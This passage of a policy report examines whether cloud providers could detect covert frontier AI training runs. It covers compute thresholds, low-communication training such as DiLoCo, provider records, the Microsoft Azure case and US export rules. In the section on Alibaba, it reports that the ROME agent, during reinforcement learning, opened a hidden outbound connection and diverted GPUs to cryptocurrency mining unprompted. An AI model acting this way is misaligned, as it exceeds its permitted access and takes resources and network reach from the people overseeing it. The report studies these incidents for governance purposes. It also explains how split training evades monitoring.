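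Their method first sorts each job by its total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds the limits on all three or if the customer declares it as training. If it exceeds only one or two, it counts as "potentially training". The limit on total operations has to be much lower than the legal threshold to include small parts of a run. For a legal threshold of 10^26, they suggest 10^24.

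The method then adds up one customer's possible training jobs that ran one after another, or that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the combined total or speed is high enough for frontier training, the customer's work goes to an inspector.

Seferis and Fist argue that disguises can't defeat this method, because a developer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. Their argument is good, but many harmless jobs also perform a lot of operations. At their rated speed, 130 H100s perform 10^24 operations in 90 days, so the method would mark almost any sizeable chatbot service as possible training. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections because so few companies can afford a frontier run. But if legislators lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic has proposed, and the method's limit fell in proportion,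 the method would mark a 90-day job on only 13 H100s.

The method also depends on every host recognising its own part of the run as possible training, since any part a host misses is left out of the total. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reliable recognition of training as unsolved, especially when customers disguise or split their work, and the chip classifier in the previous section has only been tested on single servers. The method starts from one customer's identity, so two companies secretly training one model would look like two smaller customers unless somebody compared the traffic between them. Seferis and Fist support their method by reasoning through these cases and report no test on real or simulated job records.

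Seferis and Fist name two trends that could weaken it. Algorithms keep improving, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limits. More seriously, developers might learn to train a model in parts that hardly communicate, for example by training the experts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combining them at the end. They doubted that such methods would work at the frontier, because the experiments they knew of trained models of at most a billion parameters on four servers. Developers have since trained much larger models this way.

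### How companies train across several sites

Training one model in several places is not suspicious in itself. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across multiple data centres, although neither company has published the distances between them. Companies split runs mainly because the largest already needed well over 100 megawatts in 2025, and that much power is easier to find in several places than in one. Kryś and colleagues call such training "distributed" when a single organisation coordinates it and "decentralised" when many participants contribute chips and nobody is in charge.

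Ordinary training methods need very fast links between sites. Suppose two sites each train copies of a 400-billion-parameter model and exchange gradients every 10 seconds. At 2 bytes per value, each site has to send 800 GB per step, or 640 Gb/s. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a modern optical link over 1,000 km of standard fibre and found that one wavelength could carry 52 billion 16-bit values a second, or about 830 Gb/s. One exchange would take 7.7 seconds, which fits within the step if the chips keep computing during the exchange. A fibre can carry many wavelengths, so a company with its own long-distance network, like the one between Microsoft's Fairwater sites, can train across regions without changing its methods much.

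A tenant could rent a fast link between two sites from the provider, but the provider would then know about it. Over a connection of 2 to 5 Gb/s, each exchange would take 21 to 53 minutes, and the chips would be idle almost all the time. To split a run over ordinary connections, a developer has to exchange much less data.

### Low-communication training

The best-known way to do this is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Several groups of chips start with the same weights, θ_old. Each group trains its own copy of the model alone for a number of steps, H, on different examples, and arrives at slightly different weights, θ_m. The M groups then average their changes:

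Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

The software treats this average as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, with some momentum from earlier updates. All groups then continue from the new weights. Each exchange is about as large as in ordinary training but happens only once every H steps.

The first experiments went up to 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) extended the method to 1.1 billion, with four groups on different continents that trained for about 67 minutes between exchanges. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments, sends them at different times while training continues, and shortens each value to 4 bits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates the combined reduction in bandwidth at about 100-fold.

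In these versions, every group still had to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. Each group sends fragments of the model to a central program, which updates the shared model with whatever has arrived. If one group fails, the others carry on. In the experiments, the model had 24 fragments, and each group exchanged one at every step.

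The loss of quality was small. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training, and did equally well on images. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reported that the company had also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. In simulations of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, while ordinary training needed 198 Gb/s.

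Developers outside the large companies have trained bigger models over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest completed run in the table, which trained a model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Volunteers supplied the chips and received rewards through a blockchain. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a 107-billion-parameter model, but only for 4,000 steps and on a network artificially slowed to 1 Gb/s.

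Two other projects divided the model itself into stages, so each participant held only a few layers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agora* with 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs, and Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports an early run with 100 billion parameters. Each part of the run can then be much smaller, but neighbouring stages have to exchange data for every batch of examples. Avraham and colleagues had to compress that traffic about a hundredfold.

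| Run | Parameters | Chips | Exchanges between groups | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of training | Chips waited 18% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | About 160 B200s | 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training | Chips waited 5.5% of the time |
| DiLoCoX test | 107 billion | 160 A800s | Every 125 steps at first, during training | Error of 4.20, against 3.90 for ordinary training |
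| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | 8.6 billion | 330 machines | Constant, between stages | 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Single A100s | Constant, between 16 stages | About 65% of data-centre speed |

All of these runs are small by frontier standards. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a twentieth of the European threshold and less than a two-hundredth of the Californian one. The model's test results were similar to those of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that it would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but is a bit old-fashioned now.

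The evidence doesn't settle whether these methods would work as well for a frontier run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that their method does better relative to ordinary training as models grow. But in the DiLoCoX test, the model typically gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability than the ordinarily trained model did. That is a large difference, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible, and the test was too short to show whether it would shrink. Reddy found that a small language model tolerated very coarse updates early in training, but notes that nobody has measured how precise updates must be near the end.

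### What splitting hides and what it costs

Low-communication training greatly weakens the network trace. If the two sites in the earlier example exchanged updates every 100 steps at 4 bits per value, their average traffic would fall from 640 Gb/s to 1.6 Gb/s. By an estimate from Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, a 10,000-GPU site that sent its caches elsewhere would produce more than a thousand times that lower rate.

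Training that needs little communication is a problem for Seferis and Fist's method, which identifies the parts of a split run by the data they exchange. They argued that even a thousandfold reduction would leave enough traffic to detect, and that the exchanges would form a regular pattern. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold, so they sent over 4,000 times less data than if they had exchanged uncompressed gradients at every step. Decoupled DiLoCo replaces the large bursts of data with a small, steady flow. A provider could lower the amount of traffic that triggers an alert, but it would then also flag backups, copied datasets and other routine transfers.

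Decoupled training also weakens the evidence from failures, as Meta already does by dividing its largest jobs into groups. It also helps a provider use scattered idle chips. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with four groups and added twelve more whenever spare chips were available. This shortened the run by 38% without reducing accuracy, while ordinary training on the same chips shortened it by only 20%.

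Each part still trains in the ordinary way, however, with heavy traffic and frequent synchronisation between its chips. The parts of a large run are also still large. A run of 10^26 FLOP divided equally among five providers would occupy about 7,400 H100s at each for 90 days, over three times as many chips as the largest generative-AI job in Alibaba's shared cluster. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 740 at each, which few large providers would find unusual. Splitting is therefore much more useful for hiding runs near the European threshold than the largest ones.

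*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) projected that each new generation of models would need about ten times as much computation, so a developer would need more and more providers to keep each part of a run small. That obstacle looks weaker now that Anthropic has trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

The lost efficiency would not deter a well-funded developer. If the chips sat idle as often as in Covenant-72B, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 39,000 H100s instead of 37,000, adding $7 million to $14 million in rent. At Agora's efficiency, it would need 59,000 chips, adding $70 million to $140 million. The lower estimate is probably more accurate for a developer that rents whole servers in data centres, because much of Agora's loss came from consumer GPUs and home internet connections.

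The practical demands may be harder to meet. A developer that uses several providers has to obtain thousands of chips from each in a nearly sold-out market, and handle separate contracts, payments and support staff. It also has to keep matching software running at all of them. Agora, for example, verifies each participant's software before admitting it. Every contract and exchange creates a record that could link one part of the run to another. The runs in the table don't show how well such records can be hidden, because their developers wanted publicity and more participants.

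### Who could connect the parts

A single provider is in the best position to recognise a split run. *Governing Through the Cloud* considers this relatively straightforward when the run is spread over the provider's own data centres, because the provider has the customer's records from all of them. If the customer uses several names, the provider has to look for traffic between accounts over a long enough period. Huawei Cloud's LLMPrism needs only one minute of traffic to reconstruct an ordinary training job. If exchanges were as rare as Covenant-72B's, a randomly chosen minute would overlap with one only about 10% of the time, but an hour of records would include two or three.

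When a run is split across providers, each provider sees only its own customer and some traffic to an outside address. Kryś and colleagues think that traffic volumes and addresses might be enough to match the parts, but that this would be difficult unless providers share information. They also expect that developers could disguise the pattern. Sometimes another company holds the evidence that links the parts. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage run by Cloudflare, so Cloudflare was better placed than their hosts to see that they were working together.

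Providers can't currently do this matching. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the reporting system they assume only partly exists. They see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They suggest that providers could start exchanging information voluntarily. A regulator that learns of large runs only from their developers has no job records to compare. Rules on identifying customers would help only if somebody combined the results.

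A treaty would give inspectors more ways to detect a split run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a treaty proposed by the research institute itself, which would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be registered. A simulation of distributed training showed that a state or company might still combine many smaller, unregistered clusters. MIRI therefore added a limit on the chips' total memory, which it estimates would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier run and require five times as many sites. Tens of thousands of sites would need technicians, any of whom might report the operation, and an inspector who found one site might be able to trace others from it.

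That reasoning applies less well to a run inside known clouds. A developer there could use a few large sites instead of thousands of small ones, and the technicians would have ordinary reasons to be at work. The developer's own engineers would be the people most likely to know that the parts belong to the same run.

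## Which staff and systems inside a provider would notice

A provider's staff would almost certainly notice a job as large as a frontier training run, even without looking for it. A run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 37,000 H100s for 90 days, and staff would have to find the chips, approve the order, repair the machines and send the bill. They would find it harder to tell what the job was for, because the people who handle the machines and the money don't normally see the customer's code, data or finished model.

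### Who holds which record

The table shows what nine parts of a provider would see if a tenant paid for such a run. The entries for sales, storage and network operations are inferences from the size of the job and the traces it leaves, because published accounts describe those areas less well than quotas, scheduling and security.

| Function | Record or alarm | What the run would show | Innocent explanation |
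|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity planning | Forecasts and reservations at each site | 37,000 neighbouring chips unavailable to others for three months | A large customer or a product launch |
| Sales and account management | Contract, stated purpose, expected revenue | An order worth $120 million to $240 million | Training a declared model, or serving a popular one |
| Quota approval | Requests to raise a customer's limit | One huge request or many related ones | A growing business |
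| Scheduler administration | Size, owner, machines and duration of each job | The largest job in most shared clusters, or a chain of such jobs | An approved research project |
| Network operations | Traffic on each link, flow records | Heavy, regular exchanges among thousands of machines | Ordinary training, or a service that spreads a model over many servers |
| Reliability engineering and hardware repair | Fault alerts, repair tickets | 11 to 30 failures a day, with many machines stopping together | Normal for a job of this size |
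| Storage | Space used, bursts of writing | Checkpoints of several terabytes at regular intervals | Backups or research data |
| Security monitoring | Alerts about stolen accounts and known malicious programs or addresses | Usually nothing | None needed |
| Billing and finance | Chip-hours used, invoices, unpaid balances | $1.3 million to $2.7 million a day | The customer pays what the contract says |

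A large job is easy to explain innocently because customers rent accelerators largely to train and serve models. Large jobs with no users waiting for answers are also ordinary. *Cap-and-Track* (2026) describes six background inference workloads in one production system. Their fleets peaked at more than 4,000 accelerators, slightly more than a 90-day training run of 10^25 FLOP would need.

Quota reviewers would learn of a tenant's plans early. Providers limit how many chips each customer can use, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, notes that raising the limit may require the provider's approval. Even a small increase can involve a review. In *Cap-and-Track*, engineers who already had a GPU quota still went through one to enlarge a fleet from 34 to 45 H100s. But a quota doesn't guarantee that chips will be available.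 The same system buys some of its capacity under a quota that reserves no hardware, and the provider refuses requests when other customers are using too much of the shared pool. A synchronised run can't work that way, so its developer needs a reservation, which means the capacity planners have to know about it too.

*Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that allocates several hundred thousand accelerators among teams that train models. Traditionally, each business unit had a fixed pool, and planners decided every three or six months how many chips each team would get. In the new system, teams receive credits, software bids on their behalf, and an internal market sets a price for each type of chip about once a minute. Every five minutes, the system charges teams for the chips they have occupied. It also stores the inputs and results of each auction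 so engineers can replay it exactly.

These records could help an investigator reconstruct which team was entitled to how many chips, and when. But the market also leaves fewer people in a position to notice a hidden run. A team that wanted many more chips in the middle of a quarter used to negotiate with its unit's administrators, who had to decide which other team would lose them. The market can absorb the arrival or loss of hundreds of thousands of chips without that negotiation.

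Reliability engineers would probably have the most frequent contact with the run, because something would break every hour or two. Large tenants have specialists for dealing with providers. Martin Smith, for example, helps operate GPU fleets for Nvidia on other companies' clouds, and part of his job is to connect Nvidia's engineers with the cloud providers. Through such contacts, a provider's engineers could easily learn that one broken machine holds up thousands of others, which is good evidence of training. But the fault codes they need to repair the machine contain no information about what the model is learning.

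Storage staff would see less evidence of the run than its size suggests. A checkpoint of a 400-billion-parameter model takes about 5.6 terabytes, assuming 14 bytes per parameter for the weights and the other values needed to resume training. Keeping one for every hour of a 90-day run would take about 12,000 terabytes, but a developer could keep only the last ten, which would take 56 terabytes, a small amount for a customer spending over a million dollars a day.

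### What customers can keep from staff

If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider's staff cannot read its stored files or the traffic between its machines, but they can still measure the volume of both. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect data while a program is using it, because the processor has to decrypt it first. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted in main memory, so an administrator of the host machine can't simply read it there. It conceals the model and the training data, but not how many machines the customer has rented, how long they have run or how much power they draw.

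A Google security service shows how these protections limit monitoring. According to Google Cloud's documentation, it scans the memory of customers' virtual machines for programs that mine cryptocurrency, once when each machine starts and then every 30 minutes. But Google Cloud's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, which introduced the service, describes it as optional and says it will never process memory from machines that use confidential computing. Under the same rules, a scan for training software would miss any tenant that declined it, and it would also flag customers that train models openly.

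Contracts can prohibit a use without giving the provider any new way to detect it. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Microsoft had banned cryptocurrency mining on Azure without prior approval, and that Google, Oracle and DigitalOcean had similar rules. A ban on undeclared frontier training would likewise give a provider grounds to cut off a customer, but staff would need evidence of what the customer was doing, and the same contracts usually promise to keep the customer's data private.

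### An Israeli military unit on Azure

Microsoft was bound by such a promise when it investigated an Israeli military customer in 2025. The case involved storage and AI services, not training, but it is the best-documented example of a large provider trying to work out a customer's purpose from the provider's own records.

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published with Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The reporters spoke to 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

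According to these sources and documents, many Microsoft staff knew the customer was important. Engineers had been building a separate area of Azure with Unit 8200 since early 2022, and one document described daily contact. The company expected hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue over five years, which is comparable to the cost of renting compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run. By July 2025, about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were stored in the Netherlands, though it is unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

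Fewer people seem to have known what the data was. An intelligence source told the reporters that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary weren't supposed to learn exactly what the unit was storing. But the source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out", because the unit had said that it was out of space and that the files were audio. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reports that Microsoft's engineers had been asked not to mention the unit by name. Microsoft told +972 Magazine that the project was not secret and that the company had been unaware of any surveillance of civilians.

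In May, Microsoft (2025) said that it and an outside firm had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products, interviewing dozens of employees and studying documents, and had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. After the August article, senior executives worried that some employees in Israel might have concealed information from that review, according to the Guardian report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft launches investigation into alleged Israeli military surveillance using Azure*. Microsoft also investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters, according to Israeli press reports cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). The subsidiary's head and several managers in its governance division have since left.

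A new review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling, reached a different result. The reviewers searched Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the customer's files. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that this evidence supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and of AI services (*Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, 2025). Microsoft disabled the services in question. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources outside the company had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

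Journalists and their sources therefore revealed the forbidden purpose, more than three years after the engineers had started work. Microsoft had records of the customer's storage and spending throughout, but those records supported the allegation only after outsiders explained what the storage was for. The reviewers never established what the files contained.

Microsoft acted 50 days after the article appeared. A provider that took as long to investigate a 90-day training run could stop it only if the tip arrived in the first 40 days. A customer that is cut off may also just move its work elsewhere. Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to transfer its data to Amazon's cloud, according to The Decoder. The Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, noted that the Israeli military controlled hundreds of other Azure subscriptions and that Microsoft would not say how it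 would keep the work from moving to one of them. A training run would be harder to move than stored files, because its developer would have to find tens of thousands of available chips.

Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company will review contracts related to national security more strictly before signing them, and will re-examine how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries. The second change could matter for a government's training run, because an employee cleared to work on the run might not be free to tell headquarters about it.

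### Covert cryptocurrency mining

Providers have much more practice catching covert cryptocurrency mining than hidden training. Both can keep many chips busy for a purpose the account holder has not declared. But most of the usual signs of mining are signs of theft, which a tenant paying for its own training run would not produce.

In November 2025, attackers used stolen login details to mine cryptocurrency on the accounts of several Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers. *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, published by AWS, reports that they had miners running within 10 minutes of gaining access. AWS's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, flagged logins from unusual places, commands unusual for the accounts and connections to known mining addresses. AWS engineers then recognised the same methods in several accounts. AWS says it alerted customers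 quickly but does not say how long this took.

Microsoft advises customers to watch for unexpected quota increases, which are among the first things its own investigators check. In some attacks, the increase came up to a month before the attackers started any machines. Other signs include an account ordering GPUs for the first time and machines in regions the customer doesn't normally use. One attacker deployed all the machines within three hours, which Microsoft attributes to the need to make a profit. Some victims faced fees of more than $300,000, which gave them good reason to examine their bills.

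A developer hiding a training run in its own account would be the account's legitimate user. The provider would see no stolen password, connection to a mining address or unexpected bill for someone else, which are signs that can reveal cryptomining in a hijacked account. If the developer already trains models, a large GPU order would also fit its history. Microsoft considers mining in a hijacked account harder to identify than abuse of free trials, because the attacker works through a legitimate user's account.

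The closest parallel is a cryptocurrency miner who lied to providers about his own accounts. In 2025 a court sentenced Charles Parks to a year and a day in prison for defrauding two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million worth of computing. *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York) describes how Parks opened accounts under various names and persuaded the companies to raise his limits. He told one company that he was building an online education business for 10,000 simultaneous students, none of whom existed.

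The companies asked Parks about questionable data usage and growing unpaid balances, but he deflected their questions, and the scheme lasted from January to August 2021. A run of 10^26 FLOP would use $3.5 million worth of computing in one to three days, so its customer would presumably face much closer scrutiny before getting the chips. Once it had the chips, a customer that paid on time would give the billing department no reason to ask such questions.

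### An unexpected alarm at Alibaba

Training can still set off a security alarm if the model does something unusual on the network. This happened to Alibaba while it was training ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code to complete tasks. Such agents practise with real software tools during reinforcement learning, so their mistakes can affect machines outside the training program.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, and that the team met urgently early one morning. The alerts included traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal parts of the network. Engineers first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

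The team found the cause by comparing the alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. Logs of the model's output showed the agent starting these actions itself, although its tasks did not call for them. In one case, it opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It also diverted some GPUs to mining. *Let It Flow* doesn't state how long the behaviour had gone on before the first alert, or how long the team took to explain it.

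The firewall detected the agent's side activity, not the training, which Alibaba had authorised. Alibaba Cloud says the firewall protects against mining programs partly by limiting repeated login attempts and applying rules derived from earlier attacks. Neither measure would detect chips exchanging gradients. A covert run could still be discovered if it trained an agent that misbehaved in the same way.

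Even then, the provider might not find the cause. Alibaba's team could read the agent's logs because it was running the training. If a customer had been running it, the cloud's security staff would have had the firewall alerts but not those logs, and the customer could have blamed an intruder. The provider would have had little reason to doubt this, since Alibaba's own engineers at first thought the same.

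### A run ordered by the provider's leadership

If the provider's own leaders ordered the run, more of its employees would know the purpose. Researchers have to design the model, prepare the data and test the results, and the encryption that protects a tenant's work from the provider would not keep them out. Other staff would have less reason to ask questions than they would with an unfamiliar customer, because an internal project has no outside contract to check and no invoice that might go unpaid. The leaders can also decide who may look at the project's records.

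Some colleagues would feel the effects without knowing the cause. In Google's market, the company gives each business unit a weight, W, which fixes its total purchasing power. The unit's administrators issue credits to its teams at a total rate C, and each credit is worth:

value of one credit = W / C

If a unit doubled its total credits by giving all the new ones to one favoured team, its other teams' credits would lose half their value. If Google's leaders instead raised the unit's buying power, it could buy more chips, and prices would tend to rise for everybody else. Thousands of employees use the market each day, and a company-wide dashboard shows current prices and several months of price history.

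Employees who saw prices rise would have no particular reason to suspect a secret run. Sivan and colleagues report that new chips arrive daily, often off schedule, and that the market regularly loses chips at short notice, for instance when a surge in user traffic requires them elsewhere. Employees would probably assume that something similar had happened. The stored auctions would show when the supply fell, but an investigator would need other records to find out where the chips went.

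The more fully a provider uses its chips, the more a hidden run would disturb other teams and the harder it would be to fit in unnoticed. Sivan and colleagues compared a market pool with a conventional one, each with hundreds of thousands of chips. Jobs occupied an average of 93% of one popular chip type in the market pool and 75% in the conventional pool. If each pool had 400,000 chips of that type, each equivalent to an H100, about 28,000 would be free in the market pool and 100,000 in the conventional one. A run on 37,000 chips would have to displace other work in the market pool but might not in the conventional one, although the free chips may be too scattered to use together.

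An employee who became suspicious would also have to decide whom to tell. After the Azure case, Microsoft created a channel called Trusted Technology Review, where staff can report concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology, anonymously if they wish, and a group inside Microsoft follows up. This could work well against a tenant's hidden run, but it offers much less protection against a run that the leadership wants, because the people who receive the report work for the leaders it accuses.

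The employee could instead go to a regulator or a journalist, but would need something specific to report. Microsoft said it opened its second Azure review because the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". A researcher who had worked on the model could say what it was for, whereas a repair technician could describe an enormous job that kept restarting, which is true of many legitimate runs.

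## What providers must know about customers and report

A cloud provider's staff can notice a large training run without any government learning of it. Most laws on frontier AI rely on developers to report themselves and place no duty on the cloud companies that rent them the machines.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, published in March 2024, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed using cloud companies as a check on AI developers. They compare this role to work that banks and airlines already do for governments. Banks identify their customers and keep payment records, and airlines verify passengers and refuse boarding to some. A cloud provider would similarly protect the models on its machines, record how much computing its largest customers use, check who they are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Heim and colleagues treat reporting to the authorities as a separate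 matter, and a provider could do everything else without reporting anything.

The proposal depends on billing records and basic technical data, which providers mostly have already. A provider could not use these to confirm which data the customer trained on or whether the customer had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The duties would fall only on customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. At the rental prices used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP is far above that threshold, but a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $12 million to $24 million, which is close to it.

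Heim and colleagues also wanted the rules to cover a company's use of its own machines. Otherwise, an AI developer that owns a cloud could avoid the rules by classifying its training as internal work.

### American rules since 2023

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their largest training runs, and anyone who owned a very large computing cluster to report its location and capacity. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast links and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. That is 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the numerical precision. The government would have had a list of the biggest sites, but the owners did not have to say which jobs ran there.

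The order also told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers, and the department published a draft rule in January 2024. The rule would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, and to report within 15 days any transaction that could let a foreigner train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Until the department set its own technical test, a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and ran on a cluster of the size described above. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 37,000 H100s at a smaller site would not have met the second condition.

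The draft rule did not cover American customers. Heim and colleagues regarded this as the main gap and suggested extending the duties to domestic customers who train frontier models. In January 2025, while the rule was still a draft, President Trump repealed the order that the AI reporting duty came from. The identification duties rested partly on a 2021 order, which the repeal left in place.

Since then, the US government has dealt with cloud computing mainly through export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips from China and other rivals. The table shows the situation in December 2026.

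| Federal measure | Status | What it required, requires or would require |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Lapsed | Developers report runs above 10^26 FLOP, and owners report very large clusters |
| Customer-identification rule, January 2024 | Proposal, still a draft when the order lapsed | Cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their large training runs |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Lapsed | Exporters obtain licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some large models |
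| Rule on H200-class chips, January 2026 | Law | Exporters to China check who will use the chips remotely |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Law | Suppliers and data centres abroad obtain licences before serving Chinese companies on a large scale |
| Remote Access Security Act | Proposal, passed by the House | Commerce may regulate remote access to chips directly |
| Cloud Security Act | Proposal | Cloud companies may report suspected misuse voluntarily |

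Congress is also considering bills on frontier AI itself, none of which is law.

The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to making providers ask customers about training. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). A cloud company that helped a customer break this rule could also be held responsible. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that providers were therefore supposed to ask, in some cases, whether a customer meant to take the trained model abroad. The government never enforced the rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally did so in November 2026, which also removed the export category for model weights.

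The January 2026 rule covers a narrower group. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, rather than presuming refusal as before. Applicants must list the intended remote users who are in China or a few other countries, or whose parent companies are. The government thus learns the names of some cloud customers before the chips are exported, but only for chips that need such a licence.

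### ByteDance's chips in Norway

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could lawfully rent one. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 Commerce Department opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in May 2026 that exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. The subsidiary could still use such chips if somebody else owned them.

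Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, Spring, rented the chips from Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips. The chips were in a Norwegian data centre, and Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to the report. At 35% utilisation, 2,000 B200s could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than the European threshold. It is not publicly known whether ByteDance used them for training.

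Nscale knew its tenant's name, how many chips the tenant had and what it paid. A company that earns almost three-quarters of its income from one customer also has a strong reason to find out who owns that customer. But Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for an American share listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Accounting standards generally require a company to disclose that it depends on a large customer, but not to name the customer.

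Under the Commerce Department's long-standing view, Nscale did not need an American licence to give Spring remote access. European law did not require Nscale to report the job either, because the AI Act places the duty to notify on the developer. The Act applies to developers that offer their models in the European market, so even ByteDance would probably not have had to report a model trained in Norway and offered only in China. The rental became public because Nscale wanted to sell shares.

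Larger deals followed. ServerNews' *Tencent арендовала 100 тыс. чипов у Oracle чтобы ускорить развитие своих ИИ-систем* (2026) reported in October, citing the Financial Times, that Tencent, another Chinese technology company, had agreed to rent more than 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle for five years. If each is at least as fast as an H100, they could perform 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, well above the Californian threshold, although they are spread over many data centres in Southeast Asia. In December, EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) put Nscale's deals with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies at about $3 billion. One would give Tencent about 6,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in Indonesia.

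These cases show that a provider can know its customer well and sell it enough computing for a frontier run without anything reaching a regulator. None of them involves a tenant deceiving its provider.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department has narrowed this gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. If a data centre starts serving such a customer later, its owner or operator must get a licence then.

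Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation:

H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At the rule's limit of about 760 H100s, a customer running the chips at 35% utilisation for 90 days would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. The rule therefore covers far smaller rentals than any frontier run needs. ByteDance's 2,000 B200s are about six times the limit. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider can't stay under the limit by spreading a customer over its linked sites.

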